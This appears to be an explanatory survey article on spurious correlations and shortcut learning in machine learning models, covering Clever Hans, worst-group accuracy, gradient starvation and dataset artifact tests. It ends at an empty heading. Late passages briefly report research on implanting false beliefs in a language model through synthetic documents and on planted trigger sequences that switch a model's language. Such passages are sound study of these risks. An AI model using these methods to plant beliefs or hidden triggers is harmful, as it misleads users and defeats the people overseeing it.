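# Detecting spurious or unreasoned decision criteria in trained machine learning models

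## What counts as a spurious or unreasoned decision criterion

A machine learning model learns a task from examples, without anyone specifying the rule it should follow. It can therefore reach right answers by a rule unrelated to the task, and people who check only the answers will not notice. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed to add, read, tell the date and recognize musical notes, and leading specialists in animal behavior vouched for him, as Beran recalls in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (2012).

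In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described how he found out how the horse was answering questions. He began by varying what the questioner knew. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them, sometimes so that nobody present could see the number. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 when nobody did. For sums, two people each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. He gave 3 right answers out of 31 this way, compared with 29 out of 31 when the people knew the result, so he was evidently getting the answers from them.

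Hans's owner, Mr. von Osten, thought that the horse could hear a question even when the questioner only thought it. Pfungst stopped asking the question in any form, and Hans still answered. Pfungst then tested whether Hans relied on sight. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. (With smaller blinders, a third of the tests had been in doubt, and several observers had concluded that Hans needed no visual signs because they counted tests in which he peeked as tests in which he could not see.) Hans was responding to tiny head movements that questioners made without knowing it. They bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, which set him tapping, and jerked their heads up a little at the right number, which stopped him. As a last check, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He asked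 Hans to add 3 and 4 and held still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

A horse that calculates and a horse that watches people's heads give the same answers as long as the questioner knows them, so watching more performances would not have shown which kind of horse this was. Pfungst had to create situations in which the two would answer differently. Beran concludes from the story that an experimenter who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the reply. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the problem in machine learning, opens with the horse and says that modern models are no different.

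### A hospital tag on a hand radiograph

A radiologist estimates the age of a child's bones from a hand radiograph by looking at the finger joints, the wrist and the forearm bones. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to sort hand radiographs into five age classes, after pasting the hospital tag "MGH" onto the training images of one class, the prepubertal children. The networks learned to use the tag to identify that class.

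The correct age class that comes with each training image is its *label*. *Training* means adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible on average. This is known as empirical risk minimization. A *cue* is any property of the input that the network could use to reach an answer, such as the shape of the wrist, the brightness of the film, or the tag. A cue becomes a *decision criterion* when it changes the network's output, whether or not anyone intended that.

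The tag is a *spurious cue* because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to the child's age. A spurious cue that a model has learned to use is a *shortcut*. Shortcuts tend to become apparent under *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. Here, the shift could simply be a new hospital that does not tag its films.

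An *unreasoned criterion* is a looser notion, covering any criterion that the model uses and for which nobody can give a sound reason, whether or not it has caused an error yet. This notion is useful because nothing in the pixels marks the tag as irrelevant, and Adebayo and colleagues state that judging a signal spurious takes expertise in the subject. Until an expert has looked, we can often claim only that nobody can say why the model uses the signal.

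Spurious criteria like the tag on the radiograph also occur outside image models. Reward models learn from human preferences to score answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. According to *The Clever Hans Mirage*, the most common spurious bias in reward models is a preference for longer answers, regardless of whether those answers are accurate or follow the instructions.

### Four situations that people confuse

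A model can ignore a spurious cue that is present in the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a fact about the data, from a shortcut, which appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. *UNMASK* (2026), on text classifiers, makes the same distinction in its formal setup, where the attributes that a model exploits may be only a subset of those that correlate with the label. In the experiments for *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026), models picked up four of the five spurious correlations that researchers had built into the datasets.

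One can test directly whether the bone-age network relies on the tag by adding it to untagged radiographs that the network does not classify as pre-puberty, then measuring the fraction whose classification changes to pre-puberty. Adebayo and colleagues call this fraction the spurious score. They treated a network scoring below 0.1 as not relying on the tag and one scoring above 0.85 as relying on it. A network that scores 0.4 uses the tag some of the time, so reliance is a matter of degree.

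**The model uses the cue, and its use does harm.** *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A cue can also do harm without a distribution shift. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses filters for toxic comments. Minority groups are often targets of online abuse, so the correlation between mentioning them and toxicity is real and stable. A filter that uses it will still flag harmless comments that contain the word "gay" or "lesbian".

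**The model uses the cue, and nothing has gone wrong yet.** This is the hardest of the four cases to notice. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were placed elsewhere, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all work well on pictures with the original arrangement, so scores on those pictures can't show which rule the network uses.

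Standard practice routinely reproduces this situation. Developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part, and *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) points out that both parts then contain the same biases. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, citing work on medical images, warns that models with shortcuts can look accurate even on test data from elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves for a class of regression models that a spurious correlation can improve performance as long as new data resemble the training data. A hospital that tags its films consistently could run the bone-age network for years without seeing an error traceable to the tag.

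**The cue is legitimate, but it looks strange to people.** Suppose the network used a fine texture in the bone that no radiologist has ever looked at. The texture might be a scanner artifact, or it might be a real sign of age. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that matching the human rule is not always the aim, and that in medicine people may want a model to do better than humans. A cue also need not cause what it predicts. In Bell and Wang's example, the brightness of the night and the range of the tides both follow the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, but the link is stable, so a model could predict tides from brightness fairly well.

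Whether a cue is legitimate also depends on what people want the model to do. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. If the aim is to classify the bird by its body, the water behind it is a spurious cue. If the aim is to classify by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's features are spurious, even though the photographs and the correlation are the same.

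### Worst-group accuracy

An average can hide a shortcut almost completely. The standard remedy is to divide the test data into groups by label and cue together, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did, and to report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Simplify the bone-age task to a yes-or-no question, whether the child is in the pre-puberty class, and imagine these results on 1,000 test radiographs:

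| Group | Radiographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-puberty, tag | 440 | 439 | 99.8% |
| Pre-puberty, no tag | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Other ages, tag | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Other ages, no tag | 500 | 497 | 99.4% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **950** | **95%** |

The average accuracy is 95% and the worst-group accuracy is 20%. In symbols, for a model $f$, an input $x$, a label $y$ and a cue value $a$ (tag or no tag),

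$$\text{Acc}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \min_{(y,\,a)} \Pr\left[\,f(x) = y \mid y, a\,\right].$$

Suppose the same network is used at a hospital that sees the same mix of ages but uses no tags. If its accuracy on untagged images stays as it is in the table, it gets about 98 of 490 pre-puberty cases right and 507 of the 510 others, for an overall accuracy of 60.5%. The drop comes entirely from the change in the proportions of the groups. Accuracy can fall even further. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes models that are accurate on average but no better than random guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed.

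Real results can look much like the invented ones. Sagawa and colleagues created the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, with most waterbirds on water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained with standard settings reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Another, trained with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, reached 95.7% and 21.3%. The averages differ by only 1.6 percentage points, while the worst-group accuracies differ by 38.7.

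Sagawa and colleagues also gave the training procedure each image's group label and had it minimize the error of the worst group. Together with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 21.3% to 84.6%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) later reported 91.4% accuracy in the worst group and 93.5% on average for the same approach, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

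Worst-group accuracy measures the damage from a cue, such as the background, that people have already identified and labeled in every test image. It cannot reveal a cue that nobody has thought of. It is also noisy, because the groups that expose a shortcut are small almost by definition. With 10 correct out of 50, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. A group can also score badly because its images are hard. Low worst-group accuracy is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but proving one requires an intervention, such as pasting the suspected cue into images and checking whether the predictions change.

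### Different names, and what they disagree about

A literature search for this problem under one name will miss much of the relevant work. Steinmann and colleagues found separate lines of work on shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behavior and confounders, all about the same basic failure and mostly without precise definitions. *The Clever Hans Mirage* adds group robustness and simplicity bias, and treats domain generalization as closely related. "Group robustness" emphasizes even performance across subgroups, "simplicity bias" emphasizes a suspected cause (networks tend to learn simple patterns first), and "domain generalization" emphasizes performance in settings not represented in the training data.

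"Confounder" is the most confusing of these terms because it is used in two senses. In research on causality, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. In the bird example, the confounder is the bird's own characteristics, which influence where it lives and determine whether it counts as a waterbird. The model should base its decision on these characteristics. Many machine learning papers instead use "confounder" for the background. Steinmann and colleagues recommend "shortcut" for that second meaning.

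Beyond the differences in naming, researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, the word means that the correlation is not causal. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found that only 12 (4%) used it in this sense. Papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalize to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), is harmful (28%), or is one a human would not use (18%). Some papers fell into more than one category. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that there is still no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

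*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives one of the cleanest recent definitions. It splits the input into two parts and counts one as spurious if, given the other, it helps predict the answer in the training data but doesn't help at all in deployment. This is precise, and it makes spuriousness depend on where the model will be used. If a hospital will always tag its pre-puberty films, the tag would not be spurious there. Adebayo and colleagues instead define a spurious signal as one with no meaningful connection to the task. The tag would be spurious under their definition even in that hospital, but someone has to judge which connections are meaningful.

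## Why training does not check whether data or rules make sense

Nothing went wrong in the training of the network that learned to read the hospital tag. Empirical risk minimization, written out, is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the *loss*, a number that is small when the output matches the label and large when it does not. The examples, the labels and the loss are all that goes in. A false label enters the sum in the same way as a true one. If a rule that reads the tag and a rule that reads the wrist give the same outputs on the training radiographs, they get the same value, and the formula has no place for a radiologist's opinion of either.

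Developers often penalize large parameters, which puts some rules at a disadvantage. But the penalty depends only on the size of the parameters, and a silly rule may need smaller ones than a sensible rule.

### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that standard neural networks can fit randomly labeled training images without error. Low training error is therefore not evidence that the labels make sense. The result also challenged classical theory, which explained a model's success on new data by limits on what the model could fit.

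Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the experiment to see how such networks handle new images. They trained 20 networks, each from different random starting parameters, on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, their accuracy stayed near chance, and they grew more confident and disagreed more as training continued. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little. Disagreement between networks can therefore expose labels that follow no pattern, but it would not expose the hospital tag, because every network could learn the tag.

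Networks take longer to learn random labels than true ones. Attri and Guth estimated that, for very large training sets, a network needs to see each image about 10 times to reach 95% training accuracy with true labels, and about 35 times with random ones. Some methods for finding wrong labels use such differences, but models don't always learn wrong labels more slowly. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a study of arithmetic tasks with some wrong answers in the training data, found that models memorized the wrong answers faster than the right ones.

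*Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models answered nearly all of the mislabeled sums correctly, although those correct answers never appeared in the training data. With further training, the models came to reproduce the wrong answers. For a while they had a rule that contradicted the bad labels, but the loss counted each correct answer to a mislabeled sum as an error.

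### A linear example

A model with two weights is enough to show how a tag can outweigh a perfectly good feature. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The model computes the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the sign of $s$. The core feature, say the state of the wrist bones, is $x_1 = y$, and the tag is $x_2 = 3y$. Both predict the label perfectly, but the factor of 3 makes the tag the stronger signal, as white letters on a dark film might be.

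Any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 > 0$ classify every training example correctly, so infinitely many rules fit the data equally well. Researchers call this *underspecification*. Something other than the data has to determine which rule is chosen, and a common choice is the smallest weights that give every example a *margin* $y\,s$ of at least 1. That means minimizing $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ subject to $w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1$, and the solution is $(0.1, 0.3)$.

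| Rule | Weights | Sum of squares | Tag agrees | Tag reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | (1, 0) | 1.00 | right | right |
| Tag only | (0, 0.33) | 0.11 | right | wrong |
| Smallest weights | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.10 | right | wrong |

With the smallest weights, the score of a positive example is $0.1 + 0.9 = 1$, 90% of which comes from the tag. If the tag reverses, the score becomes $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$ and the model is wrong every time. Training doesn't arrive at the sensible rule because that rule's weights have ten times the sum of squares.

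Adding a few counterexamples does not stop the model from relying on the tag at first. Suppose the tag disagrees with the label in 5% of the training examples, so that only the core feature is always right. Training usually uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, and weights that start at zero, the first step is proportional to half the average of $y\,x$. For the core feature that is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. For the tag it is $0.5 \times 3 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 1.35$. After one step, the model misclassifies every example where the tag disagrees with the label and gets the other 95% right.

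With enough training, the model does learn to classify the counterexamples correctly, which takes roughly 230 steps at a step size of 0.1. The tag's weight levels off near 0.49 while the core feature's weight keeps growing, ever more slowly, so the tag's share of the score shrinks but never reaches zero. A developer who stops early, satisfied with 95% accuracy, gets a model that still classifies by the tag.

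The same kind of tie can occur when people fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues built a tiny arithmetic task in which each example has two inputs and an answer, such as 8 and 12 with the answer 10. "Add 2 to the first" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every training example. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, on this task and tested it on pairs where the two rules give different answers. Its answers matched the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

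Stating the intended rule in a sentence before each training example did not reliably teach the model that rule. When the sentence named the first input, accuracy on that rule in later tests without the sentence was 54.2%, lower than with no hint. Gao and colleagues got better results by adding two terms to the loss, one that rewards fitting the answers alongside a description of the right rule and one that penalizes fitting them alongside a description of the wrong rule. Accuracy rose to between 96.3% and 100%. People can therefore put a judgment about rules into the training objective, provided they already know which wrong rule to guard against.

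### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In the linear example, the model relies on the tag because the tag is larger. Deeper networks can also rely on a tag because it is simpler, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* illustrates this with handwritten digits colored red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and the color usually indicates the answer. The network learned the color at the start of training, and the digit itself became dominant only later.

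*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that how well a cue predicts the label early in training strongly affects shortcut learning. When texture was highly predictive early on, image models scored well on pictures where texture and object matched but often failed where they conflicted. Degrading the pictures did not reliably help as long as texture still predicted the label.

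The better feature may never catch up with the one learned first, and *gradient starvation* is one reason. Under the logistic loss, the gradient from an example with margin $m$ is scaled by $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 at the start of training. In the version of the linear example where the tag always agrees, the margin is 3 by the time the weights reach $(0.3, 0.9)$, and the factor has fallen to 0.047, less than a tenth of its initial value. The tag supplies 2.7 of that margin. Because the tag has already made the examples easy, they provide little gradient to increase the core feature's weight.

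### A proof that the shortcut comes first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar, proves that this can happen in a network that learns its own features. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a batch of examples.

Each input is a list of $d$ entries, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two entries differ and $-1$ when they are equal. This is the XOR function. It is a small but real challenge, because neither entry on its own says anything about the label and a network has to combine them. The third entry is the spurious cue, and it equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$. The remaining entries are noise. The network has two layers and $p$ units,

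$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x),$$

and SGD trains both layers together, as in ordinary practice.

The theorem covers very strong correlations, where $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. It applies after about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR if the cue were absent. With high probability, the network's accuracy is then at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on inputs where the cue agrees with the label and at most $d^{-C}$ where it disagrees, for a large constant $C$. So as $d$ grows, average accuracy approaches 100% and worst-group accuracy approaches zero.

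In the proof, the weight on the cue and the weights on the XOR signal both grow geometrically at first, but the cue gets a steady extra push that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so it soon dominates the output. Starvation follows because the cue gives most examples a large margin, and the growth of the signal weights shrinks exponentially with that margin. The signal weights therefore stay small for the rest of the training period that the theorem covers.

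The outlook is better when the fraction of counterexamples stays fixed as $d$ grows, but LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with simulations and an idealized calculation for a single unit, not a full proof. In simulations with $d = 100$ and enough counterexamples, several units picked up the XOR signal around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, though it kept the cue in a separate set of units. This matches the linear example, where with 5% counterexamples the core feature recovered late in training and the tag kept some weight. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks, inputs of $\pm 1$, fresh data at every step, and one signal competing with one cue, whereas real data can contain many signals and cues.

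A second theoretical result from 2026 seems to point the other way. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* derives that descent on the full dataset favors shortcuts, while SGD with small batches favors core features. Its experiments with colored digits also showed less shortcut bias with smaller batches. The two results rest on different assumptions. The XOR proof needs large batches, which have little randomness, and starts from an untrained network, while the game-theoretic analysis assumes that the network already contains one part for the core feature and another for the shortcut. In both works, the shortcut comes first. Whether the core feature later takes over seems to depend on the number of counterexamples, the length of training and the noise in it. Neither theory models large modern networks closely enough to predict the outcome in them.

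### Why a test set from the same source cannot reveal the problem

A random split gives the test set the same biases as the training data, and making the test set larger does not remove them. In the linear example with a tag that always agrees, all three rules in the table would tie on a thousand test images or a million, because a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same accuracy.

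A well-known image classifier used a watermark to recognize horses. According to *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the problem went unnoticed because the test pictures came from the same dataset as the training pictures. A similar problem affected tests of language understanding in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues recall that models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Because of this flaw in the datasets, the scores overstated what the models could do. Lee and colleagues say that people often find such flaws by chance or intuition.

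The usual advice is to test a model on data in which the suspected cue no longer predicts the label. *Shortcuts*, a 2020 article in The Gradient by three of the researchers behind *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that such tests should become standard and would have to keep changing as models learn subtler shortcuts. But like worst-group accuracy, these tests only work for cues that someone has already thought of.

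### Does prior knowledge protect pretrained models?

Most of the networks so far were trained from scratch, and a network with no prior knowledge of bones has little basis for treating a tag as an implausible clue to age. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text, including medical text, and if asked would probably answer that a hospital's initials don't reveal a child's age. Perhaps that knowledge would keep such a model from adopting the rule.

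The loss gives training no way to check whether the data make sense. When a language model assigns probability $p$ to the answer in the training data, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to that answer's score is proportional in size to $1-p$, which is 0.1 for an answer the model considers 90% likely and 0.99 for one it considers 1% likely. An implausible answer therefore produces a larger correction. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to correlations, arguing that the less likely a correlation in the fine-tuning data is under the pretrained model, the larger the gradient it produces. This extension assumes that the gradient splits neatly into a part for the task and a part for the spurious factor.

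Prior knowledge can still help by giving the model a better starting point, but in the linear model this only delays the shortcut. Suppose the model starts at $(2, 0)$, as if it had already learned to read bones, and trains on data in which the tag always agrees with the label. The examples already have a margin of 2, so the initial gradient is only about a quarter as large as it would be from zero. The tag's weight still grows three times as fast as the core feature's. With a step size of 0.1, the model starts to err on reversed tags after roughly 85 steps, compared with a single step when it starts at zero.

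Experiments on images show the benefit. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a network trained from scratch to tell dogs from cats relied on a shortcut, while the same kind of network relied more on the animals if it had first been trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes dogs and cats. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) tested perturbations added to images so that networks learn them and do badly on clean images. Pretrained networks largely bypassed the perturbations and still learned what the images showed. But *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* found that fine-tuning on data rich in shortcuts could quickly undo the protection a model had gained from better early training, much as in the linear example.

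Results for language models are mixed. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses from a written case. Some training cases included an early, unsupported suggestion of a diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time. The model was right on 65.8% of test cases without a suggestion, but its accuracy fell to 37.0% when the same cases included a misleading one. The model may have been suggestible before fine-tuning, so the training data may not account for the whole drop. Learning to follow the suggestions would also have lowered the training loss, since they were right slightly more often (70%) than the model was without them (65.8%).

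In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of three sizes, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on data in which correct answers had an irrelevant property, such as containing a date or a particular common word, in either 10% or 90% of examples. Accuracy was often lower at 90% than at 10%. The drop was large in a document-reading task where the preferred answers were all "no answer", but in arithmetic word problems accuracy often held steady or rose slightly. A planted correlation can therefore have little effect on accuracy, although steady accuracy doesn't show that the model ignored it.

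It is also unclear whether larger models are safer. Shuieh and colleagues saw some signs that they are, but called the evidence inconclusive. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that stronger spurious correlations made fine-tuned models worse at recalling facts and at declining questions about people they had no information on, and that going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. Larger models can even learn purely arbitrary associations more reliably. *Gaperon* (2025) trained a family of English and French language models on text with planted meaningless character sequences, each followed by a switch to another language. The 1.5-billion-parameter model switched more than 89% of the time, and the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models more than 98%. None of these experiments involved the strongest current models, which may behave differently.

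The best evidence that plausibility matters comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true. When the claim was false but did not contradict basic science, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, the model tended to use it in related tasks and defend it in debate. Claims that contradicted basic science were less robust, so prior knowledge did offer some resistance, but the model could still learn to use them. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems, though it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

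## Inspecting the training data

People can examine the data before training a model, when they can still blank out a hospital tag on an X-ray or collect more X-rays without one. The simplest methods need only the inputs and labels. Others need records of where the examples came from, a language model to describe the texts, or the trained model itself.

### Models that see only part of the input

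A quick test is to hide the part of the input that should decide the answer and see whether a model can still answer correctly. The classic case is natural language inference, the sentence-pair task mentioned earlier. Each pair is labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral, depending on whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that this inference should depend on both sentences. If so, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, one kind of *partial-input baseline*, should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

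Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI, a large dataset of such sentence pairs. The classifier used only which words and pairs of neighboring words occurred. It labeled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it reached 52% to 54%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

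The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the data. They read a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A quick way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there or that everyone is sleeping, so "nobody" and "sleeping" became signs of contradiction. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose that the caption did not mention. For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

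Gururangan and colleagues estimated how much full models gained from these cues by splitting the test set according to whether the hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap fits that conclusion but does not measure reliance exactly, since some of the examples the classifier got wrong may be hard for unrelated reasons. Deleting the easy examples can also create new cues. Without the contradictions that contain "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and become a cue for those labels.

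Data written by language models contains similar traces. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also scored well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may share some writing patterns.

One way to check questions about pictures for spurious cues is to ask a model the questions without the pictures. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a five-option task about volume. The task had a fixed layout, which can let a model use an answer's position as a cue.

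A model that does well without the images may be using patterns in the dataset, or it may know the answers. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) distinguishes these cases by training a model on the text of one part of a test set and testing it on the rest, also without images. On VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates, this raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 17.9 and 13.1 percentage points. On MMMU, which requires more knowledge, training helped little, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. The method also rates each question for bias. After the designers used these ratings to revise VSI-Bench, a fine-tuned model's score without images fell from 44.7 to 32.0.

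A low score is harder to interpret, because it can depend on the prompt and the answer format. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, either saying nothing about the omission or telling the model that the image was missing and asking it to guess. Accuracy was clearly lower in most categories when the model was told. In *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can spot inconsistencies in scientific papers, one model without the relevant material scored 53.7% when the answer options were ordinary sentences and 25.3% when they were in a structured format. Much of the cue was therefore in the wording of the sentences.

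Partial-input baselines cannot detect cues that exist only in the combination of inputs. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Each of the three labels corresponded to three of the nine code word combinations, and no code word identified a label by itself. As with the XOR function, a model that sees both sentences can use the code to reach perfect accuracy, but a model that sees only one learns nothing about the label from it.

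A baseline can also expose a problem with the labels. In some benchmarks, the task is to identify which step caused an AI agent's multi-step run to fail. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the runs could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures in the τ-bench benchmark. For the others, the label follows a convention and usually marks the point where the agent gave up. Where such runs dominate, a rule that always picks the last step matches nearly every label. On the verified failures alone, rules based on position did little better than chance.

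### Statistics of single words

A partial-input baseline gives a score, but not a list of the cues behind it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test for individual words. For a word that occurs in $n$ examples, let $\hat p$ be the fraction of them with a certain label, and $p_0$ the fraction one would expect if the word said nothing about the label. The test statistic is

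$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Suppose a word occurs in 400 examples of a three-class task with equally common classes, and 200 of those examples are in one class. We would expect about 133 by chance. Here $\hat p = 0.5$ and $p_0 = 1/3$, and the denominator is about 0.0236, so $z$ is about 7.1.

Testing many words will produce some high values of $z$ by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the threshold for $z$ at about 5. The word in the example is well above this threshold, but a word with the same 50% share and only 40 occurrences would be below it, with a $z$ of 2.2.

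Very common words can exceed the threshold with tiny deviations. For a word with 40,000 occurrences, a share of 34.5% is enough. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest $z$ values for the neutral class, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Rankings by share alone, which earlier work had in effect used, would miss many such words. But $z$ measures how certain a correlation is, not how strong, and a word with a share of 34.5% is almost useless for predicting the class. It therefore makes sense to look at the share and the count together, as Gardner and colleagues did in their plots.

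They also checked whether trained models had learned these correlations. For each class, they took the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, and gave a model each word as its only input. The model trained on SNLI assigned the class a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher, on average, for the high-$z$ words than for the low-$z$ words. For a model trained on a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. They acknowledge that a single word is a strange input, so the effect within a sentence could be different.

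The choice of $p_0$ rests on a strong assumption. Gardner and colleagues define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label, and argue that language understanding should be tested on such tasks. On this view, even the link between "amazing" and a positive film review is spurious, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear in a negative one. The assumption is reasonable for a test of understanding, but it would be a poor one for estimating bone age, where the state of a single wrist bone can be legitimate evidence. Someone who only wants to sort film reviews may also be happy to use "amazing".

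Collecting more data in the same way does not remove such a bias. Suppose a two-class task starts out balanced, but people discard examples that pair a certain word with a negative label with probability $r$. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share of positive labels is $1/(2-r)$. If $r$ is 0.2, the share is 55.6% no matter how large the dataset gets, so more data only raises $z$.

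Editing the examples can help if the edits change the label about half the time. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the typical word in the edited questions appeared with a changed answer 43% of the time, and almost no significant words remained. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited texts showed no apparent improvement. If people leave a word in place and always reverse the label, the word becomes a cue for the opposite label.

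### Utility and detectability of recorded attributes

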